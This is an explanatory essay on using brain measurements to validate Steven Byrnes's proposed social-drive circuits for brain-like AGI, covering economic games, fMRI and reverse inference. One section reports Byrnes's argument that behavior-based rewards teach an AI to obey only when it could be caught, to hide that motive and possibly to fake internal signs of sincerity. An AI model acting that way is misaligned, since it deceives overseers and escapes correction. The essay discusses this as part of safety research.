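# Using human brain responses to unfairness, others' pain, cooperation and exclusion to validate simulated social drives

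## Social drives, laboratory tasks and brain measurements

Social drives are the motives that make other people matter to a person, such as compassion, spite, the wish for approval, anger at unfair treatment and distress at exclusion. Psychologists have mostly studied them through what people do and report. Since the early 2000s, neuroscientists have also recorded brain and body responses during social encounters, using brain scanners and sensors on the scalp, skin and eyes. More recently, a few researchers have tried to write some of these drives as algorithms that an artificial agent could run. If they succeed, someone will have to check that the algorithms are the right ones. The question is whether the recordings can help or whether behavior is the only evidence available.

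Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed one such proposal in detail. He thinks engineers may someday build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general competence of a human, from algorithms similar to the brain's. Such a system would need a reward function, the part of a learning program that scores events as good or bad and so shapes the system's goals. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that programmers could choose any reward function they liked, but nobody yet knows which one would make the AGI care whether people live or die.

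One option is to copy human social drives, which Byrnes calls the "social-instinct AGI" path in *Two paths forward*, a post in the same series. This means finding the innate drives beneath human moral and social intuitions, removing unwanted ones such as schadenfreude and lust for power, and installing the rest. He suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuition and behavior. The AGI also would not grow up with a human body in a human community, so its makers could not assume it would turn out decent just because most people do. They would need to know how the drives work and how they combine with experience, so errors in the copied circuit would be serious.

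### The two subsystems

Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. In *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he describes a Learning Subsystem that takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, and its outputs are useless at first and become useful through learning within a lifetime. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its rules, which Byrnes compares to business logic, the software term for code that carries out a specific real-world requirement. One rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to under-nourishment by emitting a hunger sensation, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and cutting back on growth and fertility.

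The Steering Subsystem is named for the signals it sends upward. On this view, squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, but different innate rewards train it, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status. Byrnes uses "innate drive" to mean a Steering Subsystem circuit that issues reward or punishment. Wanting to get out of debt is a learned goal, which motivates people because of underlying innate drives. He does not expect these circuits to match English emotion words neatly. A *social-instinct circuit* is a proposed innate mechanism that turns social situations into rewards, punishments or bodily reactions.

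Byrnes's main example of an innate social drive in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* is the desire to feel liked and admired. Children show it very early, adults want to be liked even by celebrities who will never do anything for them, and people differ in its strength much as they differ in sensitivity to pain or hunger. These are everyday observations, and a determined skeptic could attribute several of them to learning. Byrnes also cites rodent research that ties social behaviors to particular groups of hypothalamic neurons, and he argues that his framework has no other place for innate reactions.

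The hard part is what he calls the symbol grounding problem. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics which implies that you are stupid. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in the cortex, built from concepts you learned during your life. Which neurons hold that pattern depends on what you learned, so the genome cannot wire them in advance to an innate reaction. Learning alone doesn't solve the problem either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when the reaction was appropriate, and the source of that signal still has to be explained.

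Byrnes has said that a solution would be readable pseudocode (a program written out for people to follow) that fits observed behavior, makes evolutionary sense, and comes with a plausible account of how neurons carry it out. Measurements inside the body are relevant only because of the third requirement.

### The compassion / spite circuit

His main worked example is in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). To illustrate, suppose Ana is looking at her colleague Ben just as he gets bad news.

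First, crude innate detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to cues such as faces, voices and gait. When one fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Over time, Ana's brain learns to switch on the flag when she thinks about Ben, even if he isn't in the room.

The flag carries no information about how Ben feels. That information comes from what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, a small learning device that uses activity from elsewhere in the brain to predict what a Steering Subsystem signal is about to do, then adjusts itself to reduce its error. One of these predictors uses Ana's cortical model of her own bodily feelings to predict her own pleasure or displeasure. It learns to associate the conscious feeling of misery with the innate displeasure signal.

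Byrnes proposes that attention lets this predictor respond to other people's feelings. When the flag goes up, it briefly disconnects Ana's model of bodily feelings from her actual body. The model then settles into whatever state best fits the rest of what her cortex is representing, which at that moment is Ben. The predictor has only ever trained on Ana's displeasure, but it now receives a pattern associated with Ben's and responds in the same way. Learning has to stay off while this happens. Otherwise the predictor would gradually unlearn the response, because no displeasure of Ana's own follows.

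Byrnes calls the episode a transient empathetic simulation, though he concedes that even this term may be too grand for a learned association between the sight of someone and a feeling. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. Ordinary empathy takes longer, often takes effort, and leaves the observer sharing the other person's state. After a transient simulation, Ana might instead feel sorry for Ben or be delighted.

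Whether Ana finds Ben's suffering unpleasant or rewarding depends on another Steering Subsystem quantity, the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. If the flag is up and the predictor is signaling displeasure, this in effect indicates that a conspecific seems to be suffering. When Ana's setting for Ben is positive, the result is a negative reward that motivates her to help, and when it is negative, his suffering is rewarding. Byrnes attributes the setting mostly to other innate circuits, and suggests that it drifts toward "friend" for people who keep bringing good things.

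Finally, the circuit scales the result by arousal, the momentary jump in alertness that comes with noticing something important. A person may feel equally warmly toward a neighbor and a boss and still react far more to the boss's mood, because more is at stake. Byrnes presents all this in diagrams, but a rough equation conveys the idea:

R = C × D × F × A

R is the reward to Ana; C is 1 when the flag is up and 0 otherwise; D is the predictor's output, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure; F is the friend/enemy setting; and A is arousal. With made-up values of D = −0.5 and A = 2, a friend (F = +1) gives R = −1 and an enemy (F = −1) gives R = +1. The product is a simplification. Byrnes suspects that very high arousal can also feel bad by itself, as when someone is overwhelmed.

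In Byrnes's account, the same circuit also makes Ana want people to be pleased with her, in addition to wanting them to be pleased. Eye contact sets off the flag and raises arousal, and a person who makes eye contact with Ana is usually thinking about her, so the circuit is most active when the feelings it picks up are about her. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four streams of reward on this basis.

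| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes's circuit is best read as a hypothesis, though one precise enough to be proved wrong. He regards the two-subsystem background, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as solid, and feels "pretty good" about the attention mechanism. He describes the specific social circuits, including this one, as "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best," but hopes they are on the right track. He has kept revising the work, and a third preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), is still subtitled "a sketch." A sympathetic essayist in the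 magazine Asterisk thinks neuroscience gives the broader theory some support but judges it "far from validated in its details," and expects that refining and testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and years of work.

### Four laboratory tasks

Testing such a hypothesis requires situations that provoke a social reaction on cue, dozens of times, in a person who may be lying still in a scanner. Researchers have relied heavily on four such situations.

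In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money, say $10, and offers a share to a second player (the responder). If the responder accepts, both keep the proposed shares; if not, both get nothing. The person in the scanner usually plays the responder and sees a series of offers, some even and some lopsided. A responder who cared only about the money would accept every offer above zero.

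Studies of how people respond to others' pain use two main tasks. In one, the participant sometimes gets a brief painful stimulus, such as heat or a mild shock, and at other times sees a cue that a second person is getting it. In the other, the participant looks at pictures or films of people getting hurt, mixed with similar but harmless scenes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more in any single round whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. In the repeated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

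Cyberball is a computer game of catch. The participant believes that the other players, usually two, are real people, but the program controls them and sets how often the participant gets the ball. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* describes a typical setup with 30 throws among three players. The participant gets 10 throws in the inclusion round but only two in the exclusion round, both at the start. To hide the task's purpose, the experimenters told participants that it measured mental visualization. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies, reports that at least 200 published papers had used the game by the time of its literature search, with more than 19,500 players.

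Some of the tasks are more relevant to Byrnes's circuit than others. Watching someone in pain is close to the case it describes, and exclusion plausibly involves the wish for approval. Mutual cooperation might involve pleasure at a partner's gain, though participants also earn money from it. Byrnes counts a sense of fairness among the products of social instincts, but the 2024 sketch has no separate circuit for it, so anyone simulating a responder to unfair offers in the ultimatum game would have to add their own mechanism.

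### What the instruments record

Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a brain region become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue uses. The scanner can detect this change, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood have different magnetic properties. After a brief event, the signal takes about five seconds to peak and another ten or more to die away. A typical scan covers the whole brain every second or two, in cubes called voxels that are two or three millimeters on each side. Each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and researchers can't tell from a stronger signal which of them were active, or whether they were exciting or inhibiting their neighbors.

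Electrodes on the scalp are much faster. They measure the summed voltage of many cortical neurons acting together, with millisecond precision. The voltage from a single event is tiny compared with the background, so researchers average over many repetitions and look for a deflection at a fixed delay, such as a quarter of a second after an offer appears. Electrodes are poor at locating activity because many arrangements of sources inside the head could produce the same voltages on the scalp. Small structures deep in the brain also contribute very little to the signal.

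Skin conductance and pupil size both indicate arousal. Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, stimulates the sweat glands. The rise usually begins one to three seconds after the event. The pupil responds sooner, but it also reacts to brightness and mental effort. Byrnes suggests that the brain's main controller of arousal is the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus with about 30,000 neurons in humans, whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. He notes that pupil size follows changes over about a second and that skin conductance is slower. Pupil size is therefore the better measure of the arousal term in his circuit. Neither measure shows whether the arousal was pleasant, so neither could distinguish compassion from spite.

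The time resolution of the brain measures also matters. If a transient empathetic simulation lasts a fraction of a second, functional MRI will blend it with other brain activity over the next few seconds, including the participant's reconsideration of their first reaction.

No scan has a meaningful zero, since the brain is always active, so researchers report a *contrast*: the difference in signal between two conditions. For each voxel they estimate how strongly the signal follows the unfair offers and how strongly it follows the fair ones, then subtract:

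contrast = β(unfair) − β(fair)

where each β is the estimated size of the response. They then test whether the difference holds up across participants. The subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share, such as looking at a screen and pressing a button. It keeps everything that differs between them, wanted or not. An unfair offer is usually also a smaller offer, and it may be a rarer or more surprising one. Getting from the contrast back to a particular feeling is a further step, called reverse inference, and needs evidence of its own.

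Three brain regions come up constantly in this research. The anterior insula is the front part of a fold of cortex deep in the groove at the side of the brain, covered by the edges of the frontal and temporal lobes. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is on the inner surface of each hemisphere, where it curves over the front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers that joins the two hemispheres. Some researchers call much of it the anterior midcingulate. The ventral striatum is deep in the lower front part of the brain and includes the nucleus accumbens. All three regions are cortex or striatum, so on Byrnes's map they belong to the Learning Subsystem, whereas the innate circuit would be mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

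### Internal validation targets

An *internal validation target* is a signal measured inside people that a simulated circuit must reproduce, in addition to their behavior. If an agent with a version of the compassion / spite circuit plays Cyberball, a behavioral test might compare how it treats the other players afterward with how people treat them. An internal test would also check whether something inside the agent changes between inclusion and exclusion as a chosen human measurement does, such as the BOLD signal in a named region or pupil size.

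For the target to be useful, the modeler has to specify the task, the two conditions, the measurement and the time window before running the agent. Otherwise, with enough variables to choose from, they could find one that correlates with almost anything. The modeler also has to specify which variable in the agent corresponds to the measurement, and by what rule. This is hard because, as Byrnes points out, a quantity like "conspecific seems to be feeling displeasure," which has its own box in his diagram, might correspond to one group of cells in the hypothalamus, to two groups that inhibit each other, or to no separate group at all.

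## Why behavior may not reveal the drive behind it

Specifying an internal validation target takes a lot of work, and it's worth doing only if behavior leaves something important open. Nobody seems to have published a full argument that it does. Parts of one appear in economics, neuroscience and AI safety, and a reconstruction needs four premises:

1. Different social drives can produce the same behavior in the situations where researchers test people, and different behavior elsewhere.
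2. Those drives differ in their signals inside the brain or body.
3. Instruments can read the human signals well enough to tell the drives apart.
4. A modeler can map variables in a simulated agent onto those signals.

If all four premises hold, an agent that matches people both internally and in behavior is more likely to have the right drive than one that matches only in behavior. The argument fails if any premise is false. Experiments with economic games provide direct evidence about premises 1 and 2.

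### Two reasons to refuse two dollars

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers $2 of $10 and the responder rejects it. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* lists several possible reasons. The responder may be paying to enforce a norm of fairness, as people sometimes do even when the victim is someone else. They may feel insulted that the proposer thought they would accept so little. Or the offer may have been lower than they expected.

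The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned the dislike of unequal outcomes into a formula. For two players, it is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which I am behind) − β × (amount by which I am ahead)

U is how good the outcome is for the player. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β, the weight on being ahead, is never larger than α, the weight on being behind. They call this dislike of unequal outcomes inequity aversion.

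In an 8/2 split the responder gets $6 less than the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects when α is greater than 1/3. The threshold is 1/8 for an offer of $1 and 3/4 for an offer of $3. Someone with α = 0.5 would refuse $1 or $2 but take $3.

A second responder might not mind the gap at all, but like money and want to avoid looking like a pushover. Refusing a low offer is worth $2.50 to them in front of other people and nothing in private. In public they also turn down $1 and $2 and accept $3, so an experimenter who ran only public games could not tell the two responders apart. In private, the reputation-minded responder takes the $2 that the inequity-averse one still refuses.

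Anyone who wants to copy the human drive into an agent needs to know which of these drives they are copying. They might also copy neither. A programmer who saw the reputation-minded responder refuse low offers might reward the agent for refusing them, even though that responder refused only to gain a good reputation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often conflate people's ultimate goals with their means of reaching them.

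### The impunity game

The impunity game follows the rules of the ultimatum game, except that the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does. If the responder refuses $2 out of $10, they get nothing and the proposer still gets $8. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejecting is now worth −8α and accepting is still worth 2 − 6α. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, so a person who cared only about money and inequity would never reject.

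Some people still reject unfair offers in the impunity game. Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, scanned 15 students at Hokkaido University while each responded to ten offers for dividing 1,000 yen, then about $10. The experimenters had programmed the offers in advance, with five even splits and five that gave the responder between 100 and 300 yen. Participants rejected about 45% of the unfair offers. In behavioral experiments, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found rejection rates of 30–40% in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection.

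These results count against inequity aversion as the only motive. The evidence is entirely behavioral, and observing the Hokkaido students' choices did not require brain scans.

Earlier work had linked activity in the anterior insula to rejecting offers in the ultimatum game. Takagishi and colleagues reasoned that if this activity reflected a preference for equal outcomes, it should not appear in the impunity game, where rejecting an offer can't make outcomes more equal. Their scans showed the activity when participants rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, so they concluded that it reflected an emotional response.

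That doesn't follow, because an 8/2 offer puts the responder $6 behind in both games, and a region that tracked this gap would respond to the offer in both. The change in rules affects only what rejecting achieves. The statistics are also weak. Each participant saw only five unfair offers, nobody played the ultimatum game for comparison, and the researchers did not correct for testing thousands of voxels, which makes false positives likely.

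If inequity aversion can't explain these rejections, concern for reputation might. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, tested this with 427 students in China. Each student played one of two impunity games, which differed in whether the proposer would find out the responder's choice. Students decided either in front of a silent experimenter or alone in a cubicle, and then dropped a sealed envelope into a ballot box. Here is how often they rejected an 8/2 split:

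| | Proposer finds out | Proposer does not find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimenter watching** | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| **Alone** | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Full privacy cut the rejection rate roughly in half, as one would expect if some of the students were protecting their reputations. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining 31% rejection rate to negative emotions such as anger, but they inferred this by elimination and did not measure anger. Some rejections may have had stranger causes. In a questionnaire with no money at stake, 26% of the fully private group said they would refuse an offer of nine yuan out of ten, which none of the motives discussed so far explains very well.

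A later experiment casts doubt on how common these rejections are. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), real proposers chose between an even split and an 80/20 split without knowing which game the responder was playing, so responders had no reason to expect worse offers in one game than in the other. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game.

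Responders also reported more anger in the impunity game, where they rejected less. Facial sensors detected frowning at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people mostly reject to punish the proposer or restore equality, and rarely reject when they can do neither. It's unclear why rejection rates differ so much between these studies. Responders in the 2023 experiment switched between the two games over 48 rounds, which may have made it obvious that rejecting was pointless in one of them.

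This evidence supports Premise 1 well. People refuse the same $2 offer for different reasons, and experimenters can reveal the mix of reasons by changing who is watching or what effect a refusal has.

### Same choice, different brain activity

The most relevant experiment for premise 2 uses a trust game, in which an investor sends some of their money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Trustees often return about half. They may want an equal split (inequity aversion), or they may want to avoid letting the investor down (guilt aversion). In the standard game, both motives lead to the same choice.

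van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated the two by hiding the multiplier. The investor always believed that it was 4. The trustee, who lay in the scanner, knew that it was sometimes 2 or 6. Suppose the investor sends all 10 of their tokens and expects 20 back:

| Actual multiplier | Trustee receives | Inequity-averse trustee returns | Guilt-averse trustee returns | Opportunist returns |
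|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The opportunist follows whichever of the two moral rules is cheaper at the time. The researchers used the trustees' choices across all rounds to classify 24 of the 57 participants as inequity-averse, 5 as guilt-averse, 21 as opportunists and 7 as greedy. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* reports similar proportions for the same game, with about 40% inequity-averse, 10% guilt-averse and 40% opportunistic.

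The researchers then looked at brain activity only in the rounds with a multiplier of 4, where the three moral strategies predict the same choice. They divided the brain into 200 parcels and compared every pair of participants. In 27 parcels, including parts of the anterior insula and the dACC, people with more similar strategies had more similar patterns of activity while deciding. When opportunists switched from one rule to the other, their patterns also shifted.

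This is good evidence that people can make the same choice with different brain activity, and that some of the difference relates to their motives. It does not quite show that the motives caused the difference, because people with different strategies may also differ in other ways, such as how much attention they pay to the multiplier. The measure of similarity also included greed, and greedy trustees return less even when the multiplier is 4, so part of the result may reflect different choices. With only five guilt-averse participants, any claim about a pattern specific to guilt is weakly supported.

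Another problem with using the result as a validation target is that van Baar and colleagues knew which patterns belonged to which motive only because the participants' choices had already revealed their motives. The scans added information about how the brain handles each strategy.

### The case for testing behavior alone

A skeptic could take all this as a reason to stop using brain scans. The skeptic would say that if two drives differ in any way that matters, they must lead to different actions in some situation, and researchers should build that situation. Researchers devised both the impunity game and the hidden multiplier this way. Behavioral experiments are also cheap enough to run on hundreds of people. Testers could go much further with an artificial agent, since they can copy it, reset it and put it through millions of scenarios.

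The skeptic can add that safety depends on behavior, because an AGI can hurt people only through what it does. If an AGI would behave well in every situation, it would hardly matter whether anything inside it resembled a human insula, and the resemblance would not make a badly behaved AGI any safer.

This position is strong and probably right about most of the choices a modeler faces, but nobody can test every situation, and the most important ones are hard to stage. For example, testers would like to know what an AGI does when it is confident that nobody can catch or stop it. The reputation-minded responder would pass any test where it believed someone might be watching.

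Byrnes makes a related argument about training in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from rewards. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions or on the state of the world. Examples include a video game score and a model trained on human ratings of a chatbot's replies.

Byrnes objects that a penalty for lying looks the same from the outside as a penalty for getting caught lying. Overseers will miss some misbehavior, so the motive that training rewards most consistently is to follow the rules unless the system can get away with breaking them. He expects a sufficiently capable system to learn this motive and hide it.

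He thinks setting traps for the system during training does not solve the problem. He compares it to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes, which teaches the prisoner to recognize bad opportunities. The prisoner will still walk out if the guards are gone and the door is open.

Byrnes thinks human social drives respond partly to what is going on in a person's own mind. In his compassion / spite circuit, just thinking about Ben can reward Ana. An agent with a drive like that might care about Ben even when nobody could check.

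In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes answered that his argument was about what the system would want, not whether it would get the chance to act on it. A skeptic about internal checks might reasonably reply that denying it that chance is enough. Another reader objected that a reward based on internal states has the same weakness, since the system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and he concedes in the post that he has not yet explained in detail why his argument would not apply to some rewards of this kind.

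Byrnes wrote about rewards during training, but his point seems to extend to testing a simulated human drive, because behavioral tests, like behaviorist rewards, can miss motives that don't show in behavior. But the point mainly supports looking inside the *agent*, and programmers can do that without human brain data because they can read the agent's variables directly (although interpreting what it has learned may be hard). Human measurements would be useful earlier, when a modeler is trying to work out which drive people have. At that stage the worry about a deceptive AGI mostly no longer applies, and the question is whether brain data can separate candidate drives that practical behavioral experiments can't.

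### The dopamine precedent

Neuroscience has at least one famous case in which an internal signal supported a computational model. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict future reward. At each moment it calculates a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the program's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The error is positive when things turn out better than the program predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The program uses the error to correct its estimates.

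Wolfram Schultz recorded the electrical activity of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Many of these cells fired a burst when the monkey got juice that it didn't expect. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the burst moved to the cue, and the cells barely responded to the juice. If the cue came but the juice didn't, firing dropped below its normal level around when the juice should have arrived.

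The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1, γ is 1 and the cue comes as a surprise, then after learning the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the cue and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). A monkey that licks its lips at a cue has learned something, but several theories of learning could explain that behavior. The neurons' activity provided evidence for the error, a specific quantity in one of those theories.

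Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats just as the rats received a reward they already expected. Rats normally learn little about a new cue in that situation because the reward doesn't surprise them. With the artificial burst of dopamine activity, the rats did learn about the cue, as they should if dopamine carries the error signal.

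Researchers still disagree about what dopamine signals. Some dopamine neurons respond to movement or to surprises that have nothing to do with reward, and dopamine levels can climb steadily as an animal approaches a goal. Jeong and colleagues (2022) tested the standard account in mice against an alternative in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it, and reported that dopamine release fitted the alternative better. Defenders of the standard account have replied that it can explain such findings if the model represents time and context better. Different algorithms can produce much the same signal, so a good match between an algorithm and the dopamine signal hasn't settled which algorithm the brain uses.

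The dopamine work also had advantages that research on human social drives mostly lacks. Schultz could record from single neurons and time their responses to within milliseconds, and the theory predicted whether firing would rise, fall or stay the same at each point in the task. Researchers who study unfair offers or exclusion in people usually have a slow BOLD signal from a region that responds to many other things.

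## Inferring a mental process from brain activity

The argument for internal validation targets depends on having instruments that can tell one social drive from another. A brain scan alone can't do this, because a researcher still has to infer which mental process produced a difference in activity between conditions.

It is easy to infer a mental process from brain activity too quickly. In 2007 a newspaper essay about the US presidential race reported that people who disliked the candidate John Edwards felt disgust when they saw his picture. The evidence was "increased activity in the insula, a brain area associated with negative emotions." The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* show the passage next to a letter objecting to the essay. The insula also responds to pain, taste, effort and much else, so disgust was only one possible explanation.

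### Forward and reverse inference

*Forward inference* is reasoning from a known task or mental process to the brain activity it produces. For example, an experimenter makes people angry, scans them, and estimates how often a region becomes active. *Reverse inference* is reasoning from the activity back to the process, such as concluding that a person is probably angry because the region is active. Most experiments provide information only for forward inference. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) explains that a standard contrast gives no evidence that the activity is specific to the process under study.

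Poldrack (2008) noted that reverse inference was especially common in neuroeconomics and social neuroscience, where researchers often don't know which basic processes a task involves. The ultimatum game and Cyberball are both tasks of this kind.

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of inference. If M is the mental process and A is activity in the region, then:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

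The posterior, P(M | A), is the probability of the mental process given the brain activity. The prior, P(M), is the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan.

Suppose a process occurs in 10% of cases, and a region is active in 80% of the cases with the process and 30% of those without it. The posterior probability of the process, given activity in the region, is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 0.23. Inferring the process from this activity would therefore be wrong about three times out of four, even though the region is usually active when the process occurs. If the region were active in only 5% of the cases without the process, the posterior would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 0.64.

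The same rule is often easier to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(A | M) / P(A | not M)

The last fraction measures the region's *selectivity*, which is how many times as often the response occurs with the process as without it. In the example, it rises from 2.7 to 16. The prior odds are 1 to 9 in both cases, so the posterior odds are about 0.3 to 1 and 1.8 to 1.

### What the prior depends on

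The scan doesn't supply the prior. If the "cases under consideration" are all brain scans ever published, anger at unfair treatment is rare. If they are the moments just after a responder sees an offer of $1 out of $10, it may be common. Here is how the posterior changes with the assumptions:

| Prior | Active with the process | Active without it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 30% | 0.23 |
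| 0.1 | 80% | 5% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 30% | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 30% | 0.96 |

The scan contributed little to the apparent success in the last row. The experimenter was already 90% sure before the scan, presumably because the task reliably made people angry.

The inference also depends on which other processes might be occurring. The 30% in the example is an average over all of them. Suppose that in half of the cases without anger people are reading quietly, which activates the region 10% of the time, and in the other half they are surprised, which activates it 50% of the time. If people who aren't angry are always surprised in a particular task, the 30% becomes 50%, and with a prior of 0.1 the posterior drops to 0.15. If they are always reading quietly, the posterior rises to 0.47. The region's selectivity for anger changes with the set of alternatives, even though its response to each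 process stays the same.

Inferring a mental process from brain activity is difficult in the social tasks because the competing processes tend to activate the same regions. A responder who gets an insulting offer may be angry, surprised, disappointed about the money and unsure what to do, possibly all at once.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack applied the formula to BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, to ask whether activity in Broca's area shows that a person is processing language. Broca's area is toward the front of the left hemisphere, and neurologists have linked it to speech since the nineteenth century. Activity there was reported in 166 of 869 experimental comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 comparisons that didn't involve language (8%). The ratio of these two rates is about 2.3. With a prior of 0.5,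 activity in Broca's area raises the probability that a person is processing language to 0.69.

Poldrack considered this weak evidence, even though it came from one of the best-known links between a brain region and a mental function. He suggested that researchers could get stronger evidence by choosing more selective regions or by designing tasks that are more likely to engage the mental process. He also thought reverse inference could be useful for suggesting hypotheses to test in later experiments.

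Poldrack (2011), in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, repeated his criticism of informal reverse inference but described new ways to test formally how well brain data predict mental states. Some use large databases, and others use patterns of activity across many locations in the brain.

### Neurosynth and the insula

One of the databases was Neurosynth, which Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*. The software extracts words and the coordinates of reported brain activity from thousands of published articles. To make a map for "pain", it separates the studies that use the word frequently from the rest. It counts a voxel as active in a study if the study reported a peak nearby. Then it tests, for each voxel, whether the word and the activity occur together more often than expected by chance.

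Neurosynth produces two maps for each term. The forward map shows how often studies that use the term report activity at each location, and the reverse map shows how strongly activity at that location predicts that a study uses the term. A region that is active in almost every kind of study will have high values on many forward maps but on few reverse maps.

These maps are based on the words in articles, not on anyone's mental state, and an article can mention pain repeatedly even if no participant felt any. The software also ignores the direction of a contrast, so it may count lower activity in a region during pain as evidence that the region is linked to pain. Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues (2012), in *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition*, say that the software works for broad terms such as "emotion" but has little ability to separate disgust from fear. It is therefore unlikely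 to separate anger at an insult from disappointment over a low offer.

Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to study the insula, one of the most frequently active regions in brain imaging. They scanned 17 people resting with their eyes closed and grouped the voxels of the right insula by which other parts of the brain their activity fluctuated with. This gave three parts: the upper front (dorsal anterior), the lower front (ventral anterior) and the back (posterior). They then identified the network that tends to be active with each part across about 4,400 studies, and compared the three networks with Neurosynth's forward and reverse maps for 200 topics.

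On the forward maps, the upper front network was the most consistently active of the three for nearly all topics. The reverse maps separated the networks much better. These are the correlations for three of the topics, where 1 would be a perfect match between the network and the topic's map:

| Topic | Upper front: forward / reverse | Lower front: forward / reverse | Back: forward / reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
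| Emotion | 0.47 / −0.17 | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Conflict | 0.65 / 0.28 | −0.06 / −0.18 | 0.13 / −0.10 |
| Pain | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.51 |

Emotional tasks activate the upper front network, but so do most other tasks. After adjusting for this, activity in that network is slight evidence against emotion, while activity in the lower front network is evidence for it. The numbers compare whole maps, so they can't be used as probabilities in Bayes' rule. They do show that anterior insula activity is a poor basis for inferring an emotion unless the researcher specifies which of its parts, only about a centimeter apart, was active.

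Chang and colleagues suggest that many tasks require people to sustain attention, keep track of goals and adjust their arousal, and that the upper front of the insula may be involved in these processes. Responding to unfair offers and exclusion presumably requires some of them too.

### The dispute over the dACC

Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate is similarly hard to interpret. Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011), in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control*, reviewed imaging studies and concluded that negative emotion, pain and cognitive control activate an overlapping area there. Neuroscientists had also proposed that the region detects conflict between possible responses, or picks out whatever is most important at the moment (salience).

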